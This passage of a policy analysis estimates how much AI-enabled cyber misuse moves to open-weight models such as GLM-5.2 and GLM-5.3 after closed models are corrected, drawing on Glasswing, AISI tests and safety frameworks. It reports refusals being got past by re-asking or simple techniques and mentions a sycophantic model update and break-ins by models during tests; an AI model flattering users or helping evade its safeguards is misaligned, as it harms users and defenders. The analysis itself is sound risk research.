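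These prices are for models run on someone else's computers, and running a large model privately costs more. GLM-5.2 fits on eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 1.4 terabytes when stored compactly, at half a byte per weight, which would fill ten of these chips. At the more usual two bytes per weight, it would fill 40. Long tasks need extra memory, and a model running on the minimum number of chips may be slow. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3.

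If a chip rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price), eight chips cost about $4,000 a week and 64 cost about $32,000. A criminal group could easily afford $4,000 and perhaps $32,000, but few casual misusers would pay either. At AISI's estimated price, $4,000 would buy nearly 90 runs of GLM-5.2. A private server therefore makes sense mainly for someone who attacks constantly or strongly wants to avoid leaving records.

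Smaller models run on much cheaper machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer with one high-end gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best closed models after a lag of 6 to 12 months. The card cost under $2,500. In its original text, which Longterm Wiki preserves, Epoch warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The comparison also relied on exam questions, a general index and users' ratings of answers, none of which tests a long attack.

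If that lag still held in December 2026, a model running on a gaming card would match the best closed models of December 2025 to June 2026. That seems to overstate what such a model could do in hacking. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 needed eight data-centre chips to do about as well as February's Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, and the Epoch study included only models of up to 40 billion weights, one seventieth of 2.8 trillion. The estimate is more believable for misuse that depends on writing or textbook knowledge.

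The share of people who switch should therefore rise after parity. Those who can rent servers or use a hosting company can switch at once, while those who depend on a home computer may have to wait several more months. Prices are also falling, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for a given level of benchmark performance, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). At that rate, a run equivalent to one that cost $46 would cost $5 to $9 a year later.

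### Skill and long attacks

A model that is slightly less reliable at each step can be much less reliable over a whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model cannot recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the attack 72% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds only 19% of the time. So two models with similar scores on short tasks can differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who wants the model to carry out the whole attack.

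In AISI's network test, GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 on average. A skilled attacker could supply the missing step and hand the work back to the model, but a beginner would probably be stuck. Weakness on long tasks therefore lowers the switching share more for beginners than for experts.

Correcting a closed model matters more as beginners rely on models for the harder parts of an attack. Anthropic found that AI can now do work inside a compromised network for people who could not have done it themselves. A correction that removes this help may stop a beginner completely, even if the best open model is only a few months behind, while an expert mostly loses time.

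Setting up an open model also takes skill, though less than it used to. Refusals are a small obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The remaining difficulty is connecting the model to hacking tools and keeping it running.

### Saxe's argument for a criminal market

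Misusers who cannot run a large model themselves could pay someone else to do it, and Joshua Saxe expects criminals to build a business out of this. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe writes that until June 2026, attackers who used the best closed models risked exposure. Even if they kept opening fake accounts and talked the model into helping, the company recorded everything. If the company later discovered them, defenders would learn their methods, goals and targets.

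Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed the dilemma because it was the first open model that many people considered capable of long independent work. Training it to accept any request should be trivial, and an attacker can run it unobserved in a warehouse. Compressed versions will need less equipment. Saxe expects a "dark economy" in which sellers offer near-frontier open models through an API, much as criminals already trade malware, stolen passwords and access to companies' networks. Other sellers would provide the software that turns a model into an attack agent. Buyers would need no chips of their own and little technical skill.

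If a market for criminally hosted open models forms, the share of misusers who switch to open models will rise most among people with some money and little expertise. The existing trade in criminal services makes this prediction plausible. But buying from a criminal host reduces the risk of being traced without removing it, because the host can keep records, and police can seize its servers or secretly run the service themselves. The host might also sell a weaker model than it advertises. A cautious expert would still have reason to run a private copy.

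One reader's reply to Saxe raises a harder objection. DeepSeek's V4 models were already very capable at text-based tasks, so the reader was surprised that malicious users had not adopted them as much as Claude Code. The reader suggests that big models are still difficult to deploy and that hosting companies may monitor their customers. If this is right, availability alone doesn't make people switch. Saxe could answer that DeepSeek V4 wasn't good enough at long tasks, which would fit AISI's results on the simulated network.

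Anthropic's records also cast some doubt on how much fear of logging deterred attackers, since the hundreds it banned had used a monitored service anyway. But those who feared monitoring most may never have opened an account, in which case a correction to Claude wouldn't have blocked them.

It would count against Saxe's prediction if capable open models had been available for a year and police and security companies, after investigating many attacks, still mostly found that attackers had used accounts with closed providers. Advertisements for hosted attack models would support the prediction if they showed steady prices and returning customers. A few advertisements alone would be weak evidence, because criminals also sell products that don't work.

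Rules for legitimate hosts could affect how much misuse moves to open models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asked governments to require hosting services, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. If such rules also made hosts watch for misuse, a person blocked from a closed model would face similar monitoring at a reputable open-model host. That would lower the switching share among people who can't run their own copy, though it would push some of them towards criminal hosts.

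### What threat reports can show

The best public data on attackers' use of AI cover their use of closed models. Of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic examined, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network. Anthropic chose these accounts from those it had banned because it knew enough about their methods to analyse them.

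Most of these attackers wanted help with work close to ordinary programming, which open models do well, so they could switch quickly. But over the year, use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing, or tricking people into giving access, fell by 8.6%. If attackers keep moving towards work inside networks, more of them will want help with the long, difficult tasks on which open models trail furthest.

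Saxe points to similar findings from Google and the security company CrowdStrike. Google has documented attackers using AI to write small programs for a single operation, and CrowdStrike has documented them using it to build implants, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a machine remotely. These cases show that attackers value AI's help, but they don't show how many switch models when one provider shuts them out.

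Developers can't directly observe whether misuse moves to open models after a correction. When Anthropic bans an account, Anthropic's data look the same whether the user gives up, buys a stolen key or downloads GLM-5.2. So a fall in misuse of Claude after a correction wouldn't prove that total misuse had fallen. Researchers could learn more by tracing the same group before and after a ban, using computers seized by police, malware that contains a model's address, or records from hosting companies. They would also need to know whether the group would have moved anyway, for example to a cheaper model.

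The clearest example of switching models is a defender, Hugging Face, which moved to GLM-5.2 during its breach investigation. Criminals may be just as flexible. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, according to The Next Web.

### Different shares for different harms

The ranges below are judgements based on these obstacles, not measurements. They apply to the first months after an open model can do the particular task a misuser wants, which may happen later than open models matching closed ones on a general benchmark.

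| Source of harm | Plausible switching share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A product harms its own users | 0–5% | The users weren't looking for the harm |
| A particular model misbehaves | About 0% | Another model's faults don't depend on the correction |
| Skilled attackers misuse a model | 50–90% | They can run an open model and make up for its weaknesses |
| Casual misusers | 10–60% | Many lack the skill or persistence, but hosts could make switching easy |

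A very small share of the harm to a product's own users may move to open models after a correction, because some people like the behaviour that harms them. The small group that tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before release liked it, and a few such users might look for an open model that flatters them as much. Most would keep using the corrected product.

Skilled attackers could switch to open models at a rate below the top of their range, because an open model may do the task less reliably and some attackers will prefer to get around the closed model's new safeguards. The rate would probably be near 90% for a state agency with its own data centre, but might be closer to 50% for a small criminal team attempting a long attack.

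The wide range for casual misusers covers very different people. Someone who wants fraudulent emails can get them from existing open models on an ordinary computer, so the share of such people who switch could be at the top of the range or higher. Someone who tried to break into an acquaintance's account on impulse may not bother to install an open model. If a criminal market made open models as easy to use as ChatGPT, the difference between casual and skilled misusers would shrink.

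Neither range for misuse is reliable for biological weapons, because the number of people who would try is tiny and nobody has measured how much laboratory help open models give. A low share of people switching to open models would also be less reassuring than for fraud, because one person who switches successfully could cause most of the harm.

### Permission to weaken safeguards

A company that believed nearly all misuse would move to open models might see little point in blocking a capability once those models had caught up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow for this reasoning in their safety frameworks, which set out how they handle severe risks. Anthropic allows a similar argument but requires more explanation and approval.

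OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause, which applies if another leading developer releases a model with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two levels of serious danger) without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that field (cybersecurity, for example) if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

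Staying more protective than a competitor's open model that refuses almost nothing is easy. The condition on overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the condition could be met even if ordinary extortion rose.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when deciding whether a release is acceptably safe from misuse. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The company doesn't promise to announce when it relies on this argument, or to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the other models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for depending on internal judgement with limited external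 accountability.

The company doesn't list competitors' models among the considerations for releasing a model that might act against people's wishes or dangerously speed up AI research. That is sensible where the danger is a model's own misbehaviour, because a faulty agent is no safer when another company has released one too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will maintain or improve its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, whatever competitors do. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, where open models have come closest to proven danger. Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly because other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. If it does so when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected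 its decision. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

Competitors can also lead Anthropic to raise its standards. If it has strong evidence that all its most advanced competitors have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay its own models until it can. Earlier versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving one insider's personal views.

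Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared, and the clause may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards at the time. Its *Path to Astra*, published in September, rated Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability and said that it needed stronger protections. Open models were still months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, so this doesn't show what OpenAI would do if they caught up.

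### Whether to use that permission

When an open model offers the same capability, weakening a closed model's safeguards would mean fewer refusals for defenders who can't run the open model themselves. The company's staff could also concentrate on guarding capabilities that open models still lack. Google DeepMind says that some protections have much less value to society unless all the relevant companies adopt them.

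Saxe gives another reason for giving defenders wide access to the best closed models, even if some attackers get access too. The companies that run these models constantly monitor them for misuse, while nobody monitors a private copy of GLM-5.2. If a company relaxed its filters but kept its monitoring, some attackers might return to a service where it could catch them. This would work only if the company caught them before they did much damage, and extortionists have gone from first accessing a victim's systems to mass data theft within hours.

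But a safeguard still prevents the attacks that wouldn't move to open models. If it blocks 100 attacks a year and the switching share is 90%, removing it adds about ten attacks. At 50%, removing it adds 50. OpenAI's condition on overall risk therefore depends on the switching share, which nobody has measured and which a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to overestimate. The estimate also has to be for the capability that the safeguard covers. Kimi K3's high general scores, for example, would have been a poor reason to relax safeguards on browser attacks that it couldn't carry out.

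Companies could also continue citing one another's weak safeguards to justify weakening their own. OpenAI tries to avoid this by promising to stay more protective than the other developer, but a company can keep that promise while the industry's standards fall.

There is a good case for relaxing a filter only when it covers a narrow capability, an open model has done the same task at a similar cost, and the filter often obstructs defenders. The flaw-finding task in the Amazon report on Fable came close to this, since Kimi K2.7 could do it too. Even then, a company can loosen the filter and still keep its monitoring, account bans and ability to tighten the filter again. For biological weapons, it should keep the filter as well, because legitimate users rarely need the blocked help and many people could die if the company is wrong about whether misusers would switch to open models.

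## What a head start bought, from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

A correction can prevent some harm permanently, even if nearly every misuser eventually switches to an open model, as long as defenders use the time before open models catch up to fix what attackers would have exploited. The best-documented head start began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and did not sell it to the public.

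Z.ai announced its open model GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights on August 28, 143 days after the Mythos announcement. That is about 4.7 months, within the 4 to 7 months that AISI estimated in July for the lag in cyber skills.

### A restricted release compared with a correction

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but the case still shows roughly the most that correcting a public release could have gained. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on April 7 and blocked its attack skills D days later, the block could have kept those skills from the public for at most 143 − D days. That is 140 days for a delay of three days, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o, and about 50 for a delay of three months, as with the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests.

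Before the block, attackers could also have collected working exploits, and open developers could have collected the model's answers to train on. The block would have taken the model's skills away from defenders, unless Anthropic had let some keep access.

The 143-day figure is approximate. Anthropic wrote in May that it had been scanning open-source software with the model for "the last few months", so some defensive work probably started before the announcement. The access restrictions were also imperfect, since the Discord group that got in through a supplier had the model in April.

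Other closed models caught up much faster than open ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a close relative of the restricted Mythos 5. So for much of the 143 days, the head start depended on both companies' safeguards as well as Anthropic's decision to withhold one model.

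### From finding flaws to fixing them

By May 22, day 45 of the head start, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity ("serious" from here on). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox comparison is fairly good evidence that the new model helped, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

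Anthropic's fullest published figures cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet relies on.

| Serious flaws in open-source software by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
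| The check confirmed a serious flaw | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Maintainers had received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

Anthropic forwarded 175 of the 530 reports unchecked because maintainers had asked for them. If the 62.4% rate holds for the rest of the list, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws are serious. Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and about 2% of the serious flaws Mythos Preview had probably found. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 confirmed fixes out of 1,596 reports to 281 projects, or 6%.

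These counts cover less than the first third of the head start. Security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw, so Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, and it had probably missed some that maintainers made without announcing them. But it also said that patching was a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

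By a rough projection, this bottleneck would have left more than half of the expected 3,900 flaws unreported by August 28. If Anthropic reported all 530 flaws in the 45 days after the April 7 announcement, it averaged about 12 a day. At that pace, it would have reported about 1,700 by August 28, or 43% of the expected total. It may have sped up, since another 827 confirmed flaws were already waiting to be reported. But if reporting began before April 7, the true pace was slower than 12 a day.

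A patch protects only the people who install it. The usual practice is to wait about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. To give users that long before anyone could download GLM-5.3, a patch had to be ready by July 14. Suppose that Anthropic reported 43% of the serious flaws in time, that maintainers fixed 70% of those, and that 80% of users installed the fixes. The head start would then have removed 0.43 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 24% of the exposure. The 70% and 80% are invented, but they illustrate how a very large number of discoveries can lead to much less protection than the count suggests.

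Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a company's own software, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Glasswing, put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release. The head start therefore probably helped large companies' products most and software that depends on a few volunteers least.

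### The defenders who were left out

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the original 50. The new organisations had at most 87 days to use the model before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Most of the world's companies, hospitals and local governments were never in the programme, although they benefited when a partner fixed software they used.

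Z.ai made this exclusion part of its case for publishing GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted open-source developers and smaller security teams to have advanced defensive tools, rather than have a few closed developers control them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. This suggests that Glasswing had left many vulnerabilities undiscovered, though some of those Z.ai listed may have been minor or already on Anthropic's list.

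The complaint is right about organisations with their own code and the staff to repair it. They could have found and fixed flaws without adding to anyone else's workload, so every month they waited left those flaws unfixed unnecessarily. The complaint is weaker for open-source projects, where finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty. If thousands more people had searched those projects with Mythos Preview, volunteers who were already asking for fewer reports would have received more.

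Being left out also harmed defenders less because they had other tools that worked. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. Anthropic likewise says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though they miss the most sophisticated ones. If ordinary tools were nearly as good, restricting Mythos Preview did little harm to defenders but also kept less from attackers.

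Opening the model to everyone in April would have been a poor remedy. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, so attackers would have got it on the same day as the smaller defenders. Giving more defenders access sooner would have kept most of the head start and reduced the unfairness, although each new organisation is another through which an outsider could gain access.

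### Did GLM-5.3 catch up?

Fasano and colleagues wrote on September 29 that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic had GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview try to build exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Those success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between them is:

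√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 / 410) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so GLM-5.3's true success rate could be anywhere from about 6 points below Mythos Preview's to 3 points above it. The result suggests that the two models are close at this task, but it doesn't rule out a substantial difference.

Other tests give a less favourable picture of GLM-5.3.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
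|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test of building exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Z.ai's own figures for exploiting flaws | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 160 points | Mythos Preview: 165; best closed models: 171 |

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic's test compared it with the Mythos model from April, while Z.ai's figures, which Baptista and Chen reported, compared it with Mythos 5 from June. An open model can reach the April level while closed models move further ahead. Epoch's conclusion that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in October also fits, since it puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from March and April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

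GLM-5.3 is still 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's scale, and it is hard to convert that gap into time. The best closed score rose 8 points between March and April, so 5 points could mean a few weeks. It then rose only 6 points from April to October, and at that pace 5 points would take about five months.

The choice of skill also matters. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Fable 5. According to Z.ai's model card, the largest gains over GLM-5.2 were in exploiting flaws, where scores more than doubled. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed an improvement of that size in its own evaluation,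 published on October 30. But tests such as ExploitBench supply the flaw, so a high score there doesn't show that the model can get through a company's network on its own.

On long attacks, GLM-5.3 seems further behind. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, but those are different tests, so the results can't be compared directly. In its September 17 assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but that ranking covers only open models and doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos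 Preview.

August 28 is a reasonable date for parity with Mythos Preview in building exploits. For attacks that a model carries out from beginning to end, the head start probably lasted longer than 143 days. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, so the refusals don't justify counting the head start as longer.

### The Firefox experiment

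Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the period between when a developer publishes a fix in its code and when users receive the update. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to produce an attack that could read a file on the computer of someone who visited a web page.

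The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, much of it on building a realistic test environment and running early trials, so the $1,000 covers only one more attack after that work is done. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers.

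Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed, even though they also cost about $100,000. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They also draw no conclusion about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

The experiment bears on how long the benefit of a head start lasts. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws, yet an open model could attack its browser five months later. The fixes still removed flaws that attackers might have used. But developers keep adding new code, which brings new flaws, and a published fix can reveal a weakness to anyone who reads it before users have the update. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably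 increase over the following months.

Defenders can keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them sooner. Ament and colleagues think Firefox and Chrome's current weekly updates may be too slow, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Such a change would still help after the head start ends, because it also protects users from flaws that nobody found during those 143 days. The researchers reported one flaw to Mozilla, whose October 27 fix should make similar attacks harder.

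### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, described the general idea a year before Glasswing in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). Toner argues that a capability only the leading developers have will become cheap and widespread, and that trying to prevent this indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner recommends that governments and companies instead strengthen their defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

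The Mythos case supports Toner's main claim, since there was a buffer and people used it. It also shows that a buffer can end before the defensive work is finished. Glasswing increased the number of known flaws far faster than the number of people available to check and repair them. Anthropic later formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports. If that help had been in place on April 7, maintainers would have fixed more flaws in the same 143 days. It is therefore worth funding maintainers before the next dangerous model arrives, since nobody yet knows how long the buffer will be.

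Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models. Patching one serious flaw from the Mythos scans took about two weeks on average, not counting the time needed to check the report or for users to install the fix. Two weeks is enough for urgent repairs to a few products but far too short for a programme like Glasswing.

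*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controlling which capabilities exist becomes harder as more developers can build them, so societies also need to reduce the harm a capability causes once people have it. It divides the ways to do this into avoiding harmful use, defending against it, and remedying its effects. In cybersecurity, punishing criminals who use AI could discourage harmful use, patches defend against it, and backups restore stolen or damaged data.

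Glasswing concentrated on defence, mostly against attacks that exploit software flaws. Saxe points out that no single task limits most of the criminal ecosystem, and that AI agents could help with many of the tasks involved. A company that installs every patch can still lose data to someone with a stolen password. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs. Companies could adopt these without access to Mythos Preview, so a developer has good reason to announce a dangerous capability even when it withholds the model. Glasswing also prompted many outside organisations to scan their own code with publicly available models.

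Blog Donweb reports that on October 6, 39 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but investigators often need months to find an intrusion, and a privately run model is hard to trace. Even if no serious attacks took place, we couldn't tell from that alone whether defenders had used the head start well or attackers had little use for the model.

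### Do defenders keep the better models?

Defenders may keep an advantage after an open model matches an earlier closed one, because the best closed models continue to improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of developers learning to get more from the same amount of computing power. More people can afford a model of a given capability (the access effect), and the companies with the most computing power can build better models than before (the performance effect). The leaders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and may be able to use them to protect others against weaker models.

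In this case the leaders stayed ahead as access spread, and in October they led by 11 points on Epoch's cyber index. Whether that lead protects anyone depends on who can use the better model and what they can do with it.

Hugging Face had to use an open model to investigate its July break-in because closed models refused much of the work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduces such refusals by exempting approved security professionals from some safeguards. An organisation that hasn't joined such a programme before an attack may be able to use only the same open model as the attacker.

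A better model is also no guarantee of a better outcome. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any one of which is enough for a break-in, and an attacker's model has a 20% chance of finding each. If r flaws remain after the defenders' repairs, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − 0.8^r

| Flaws that remain | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | Almost 100% |
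| 20 | 99% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 1 | 20% |

Most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few of the 100 flaws, and fixing the first 80 barely helps. A head start that ends with the repairs half finished may therefore prevent much less than half of the attacks, at least against a patient attacker with one target. Defenders are often better off than these invented numbers suggest, because attacks on well-protected software usually combine several flaws, and fixing one of them can block the attack. Defenders with a stronger model may also find flaws that the attacker's model would miss, but fixing those doesn't help against that attacker until the attacker gets a better model.

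Pilz and colleagues recognise that leading models won't always defend adequately, since for some threats attack may be much easier than protection. In software, the leaders' advantage helps most when one company can repair a product and send the update to everyone automatically. It helps least with old equipment that nobody updates, such as a hospital scanner or a factory controller. An attacker doesn't need the best model available to exploit a flaw in such equipment that has been public for years.

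### Why biology may differ

Software defenders had some unusual advantages in this case. Mythos Preview could list specific flaws, engineers could test a repair on a computer, and a company could copy the repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. No model can list and patch the weaknesses of the human body in this way. A defence against a new disease usually has to pass trials, be manufactured and reach people one at a time.

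Vaccines for COVID-19 show the difference in speed. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. That December, almost 11 months later, Britain approved the first vaccine to have completed large trials. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most people took much longer. A head start of 143 days would have ended before the trials did. Vaccine developers also knew which virus they were targeting, while a warning that a model can help design pathogens wouldn't tell them which one to prepare for.

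Publishing the details of a biological weakness can also be more dangerous than publishing those of a software flaw. Most serious software flaws should have a patch after 90 days, so disclosure encourages people to install it. If a new way to make a pathogen more harmful has no countermeasure, disclosure mainly informs attackers, and researchers may have to work on a countermeasure in secret.

Some biological defences could be put in place within a few months. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and a model could help them recognise sequences that current screening misses. As with a software patch, one change by a supplier affects all its customers, though a buyer could look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Attackers also need time for laboratory work after they get a capable model, so defenders have longer than the gap between model releases.

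Other measures, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and monitoring of sewage for new diseases, work against many pathogens but take years to put in place, so governments have to start on them before a closed developer reports a dangerous capability. In biology, a correction is therefore more likely to give time to finish defences already under way than to build new ones.

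## Estimating what a correction prevents

A simple formula can combine the discovery delay, the open-closed lag and the switching share into one estimate. Nobody has measured most of these inputs, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts. They still help show which disagreements matter.

### The formula

Suppose a closed model comes out with a dangerous capability that does the same amount of harm every month. The estimate needs six numbers:

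- h: the harm per month if the developer does nothing
- T: the number of months after release over which we count the harm
- C: the month in which the correction takes effect
- e: the fraction of the closed model's harm that the correction stops
- L: the month in which an open model reaches parity
- s: the switching share

Harm prevented = e·h·[max(0, L − C) + (1 − s)·(T − max(L, C))]

The term max(0, L − C) is the number of months in which the correction is working and no open model has the capability. It is zero if the open model arrives first. The term T − max(L, C) is the number of months in which the correction is working but misusers have an open alternative. In those months, the correction prevents only the fraction 1 − s of the harm it blocks on the closed model.

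This example uses T = 24, C = 2.5 and e = 0.9, with a lag of 6 months, which suits long cyberattacks, and a switching share of 0.9, the top of the range suggested for skilled attackers. The delay of 2.5 months is closer to the three months Anthropic needed to find its models' break-ins than to the three days OpenAI needed with GPT-4o. The correction works fully for 3.5 months and at a tenth of its strength for another 18, which is equivalent to 5.3 months at full strength. Multiplying by e gives 4.8 months' worth of harm prevented out of 24, or 20%.

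| Case | C | L | s | Months' worth of harm prevented | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled misuse, six-month lag | 2.5 | 6 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 20% |
| The same with a three-month lag | 2.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 10% |
| Nobody switches | 2.5 | Any | 0 | 19.4 | 81% |
| Discovery after parity | 8 | 6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6% |

If nobody switches to an open model, the correction prevents all the harm except what occurs in the first 2.5 months and a tenth of what would occur afterwards. The time open models take to catch up has no effect in this case, because they can cause the prevented harm only if people switch to them.

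If the developer had published the weights, e would be close to zero for misuse, since nobody can make a criminal install a safer version, and the developer's correction would prevent almost no misuse, whatever the other inputs. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites the lack of "meaningful post-release interventions" as a reason to examine more closely, before release, what an open model would add to existing ones. For a fault that harms an open model's own users, e could be well above zero, because many of them would want the fix.

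### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were in the 20% case.

| Input | Range | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Switching share | 0 to 1 | 81% to 13% |
| Open-closed lag | 2 to 10 months | 8% to 33% |
| Time to correction | 3 days to 8 months | 29% to 6% |
| Months over which we count harm | 12 to 36 | 31% to 16% |
| Effectiveness of the correction | 50% to 99% | 11% to 22% |

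The switching share has by far the largest effect. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 prevents as much harm as lengthening the lag by two months. It also changes how much the lag matters, since an extra month adds 3.4 percentage points when s is 0.9 but only 1.9 when s is 0.5. A 2% monthly risk of a public leak would lower the 20% result by only about one point.

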